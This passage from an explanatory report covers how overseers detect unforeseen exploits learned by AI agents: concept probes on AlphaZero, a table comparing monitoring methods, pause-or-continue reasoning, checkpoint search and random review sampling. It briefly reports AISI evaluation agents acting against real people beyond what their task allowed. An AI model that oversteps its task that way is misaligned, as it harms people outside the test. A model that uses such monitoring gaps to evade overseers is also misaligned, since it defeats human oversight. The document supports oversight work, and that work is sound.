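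This shows that people can learn to recognise strategies that were unfamiliar to them. However, the test was small, and it compared the players with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero, whose choice counted as the right answer. If AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's, players who learned well from it might learn the blind spot too.

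Schut and colleagues also assume that concepts correspond to straight directions in the network's activity. They acknowledge that their method would miss concepts with a more complicated form.

### What an overseer has to know in advance

The methods differ most in how much of the problem someone has to foresee.

| Method | What someone must know first | Can it find an unforeseen strategy? |
|---|---|---|
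| Hand-chosen statistics | Which quantities matter | Only if it changes one of them |
| Physical checks | What the body and simulator should allow | Yes, if it breaks a physical rule |
| Grouping games | Which information to record | Yes, but a person has to judge it |
| Reading the reasoning | Roughly what misbehaviour looks like | Yes, if the model writes about it |
| Concept probes | The concept, with a way to label examples | No |
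| Searching for new concepts | How to recognise a useful concept | Yes, but a person has to understand it |

An overseer of a game like hide-and-seek could start with physical checks and grouped games, because they take little effort and don't need a list of possible exploits. Probes make more sense once the overseer suspects something specific, especially something players rarely do in ordinary games.

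For language models that write their own tasks, the reasoning is the easiest place to look for an explanation. An overseer with an independent answer checker can then compare the model's self-agreement with its accuracy, which can reveal problems the model doesn't mention in either role. Searching for new concepts is the most open-ended approach but needs the most expertise. AlphaZero is a favourable case because centuries of chess knowledge help people interpret the results.

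### When to pause, replay or ask

An alarm doesn't always justify pausing training. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being real, pausing to investigate would take one hour, and missing a real exploit would waste 30 hours of training. Continuing would waste 0.3 hours on average, so it is better to save a copy of the agents and examine it while training continues. If the examination confirms the exploit, the overseer should pause training.

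The risks are different if the agents can affect anything outside the simulator. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had acted against real people, beyond what their task allowed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set conditions for restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while evaluations run, and a review of their design. By October, AISI could resume most of its evaluations. Although AISI was testing existing models, the same approach would suit a training run in which agents have access to real systems. Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder to resume just because the pause has become inconvenient.

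When the harm stays inside the simulator, the overseer can use saved versions, or *checkpoints*, to find when a behaviour began. A run of 458 million games with a checkpoint every million games has 458 to search. Testing the middle one shows which half to search next, so about nine tests are enough. This works only if the behaviour persists once it appears. If the learners are cycling, the search may find a later return of the behaviour rather than its first appearance. Playing the current agents against earlier versions can help detect cycling.

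Overseers can also estimate how common the behaviour is by replaying one frozen checkpoint many times. If it never appears in 10,000 independent games, they can be 95% confident that its rate at that checkpoint is below 0.03%. The rate can still rise once training resumes.

A person should watch the first few games in each new cluster, and flagged games when the alarm rate rises. They should also watch a random sample of games that raised no alarm, since every automatic check may have missed the same exploit. If the exploit occurs in 5% of those games, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. The reviewer should know what the designers wanted, but preferably not which strategies earlier runs produced, so that they don't look only for those.
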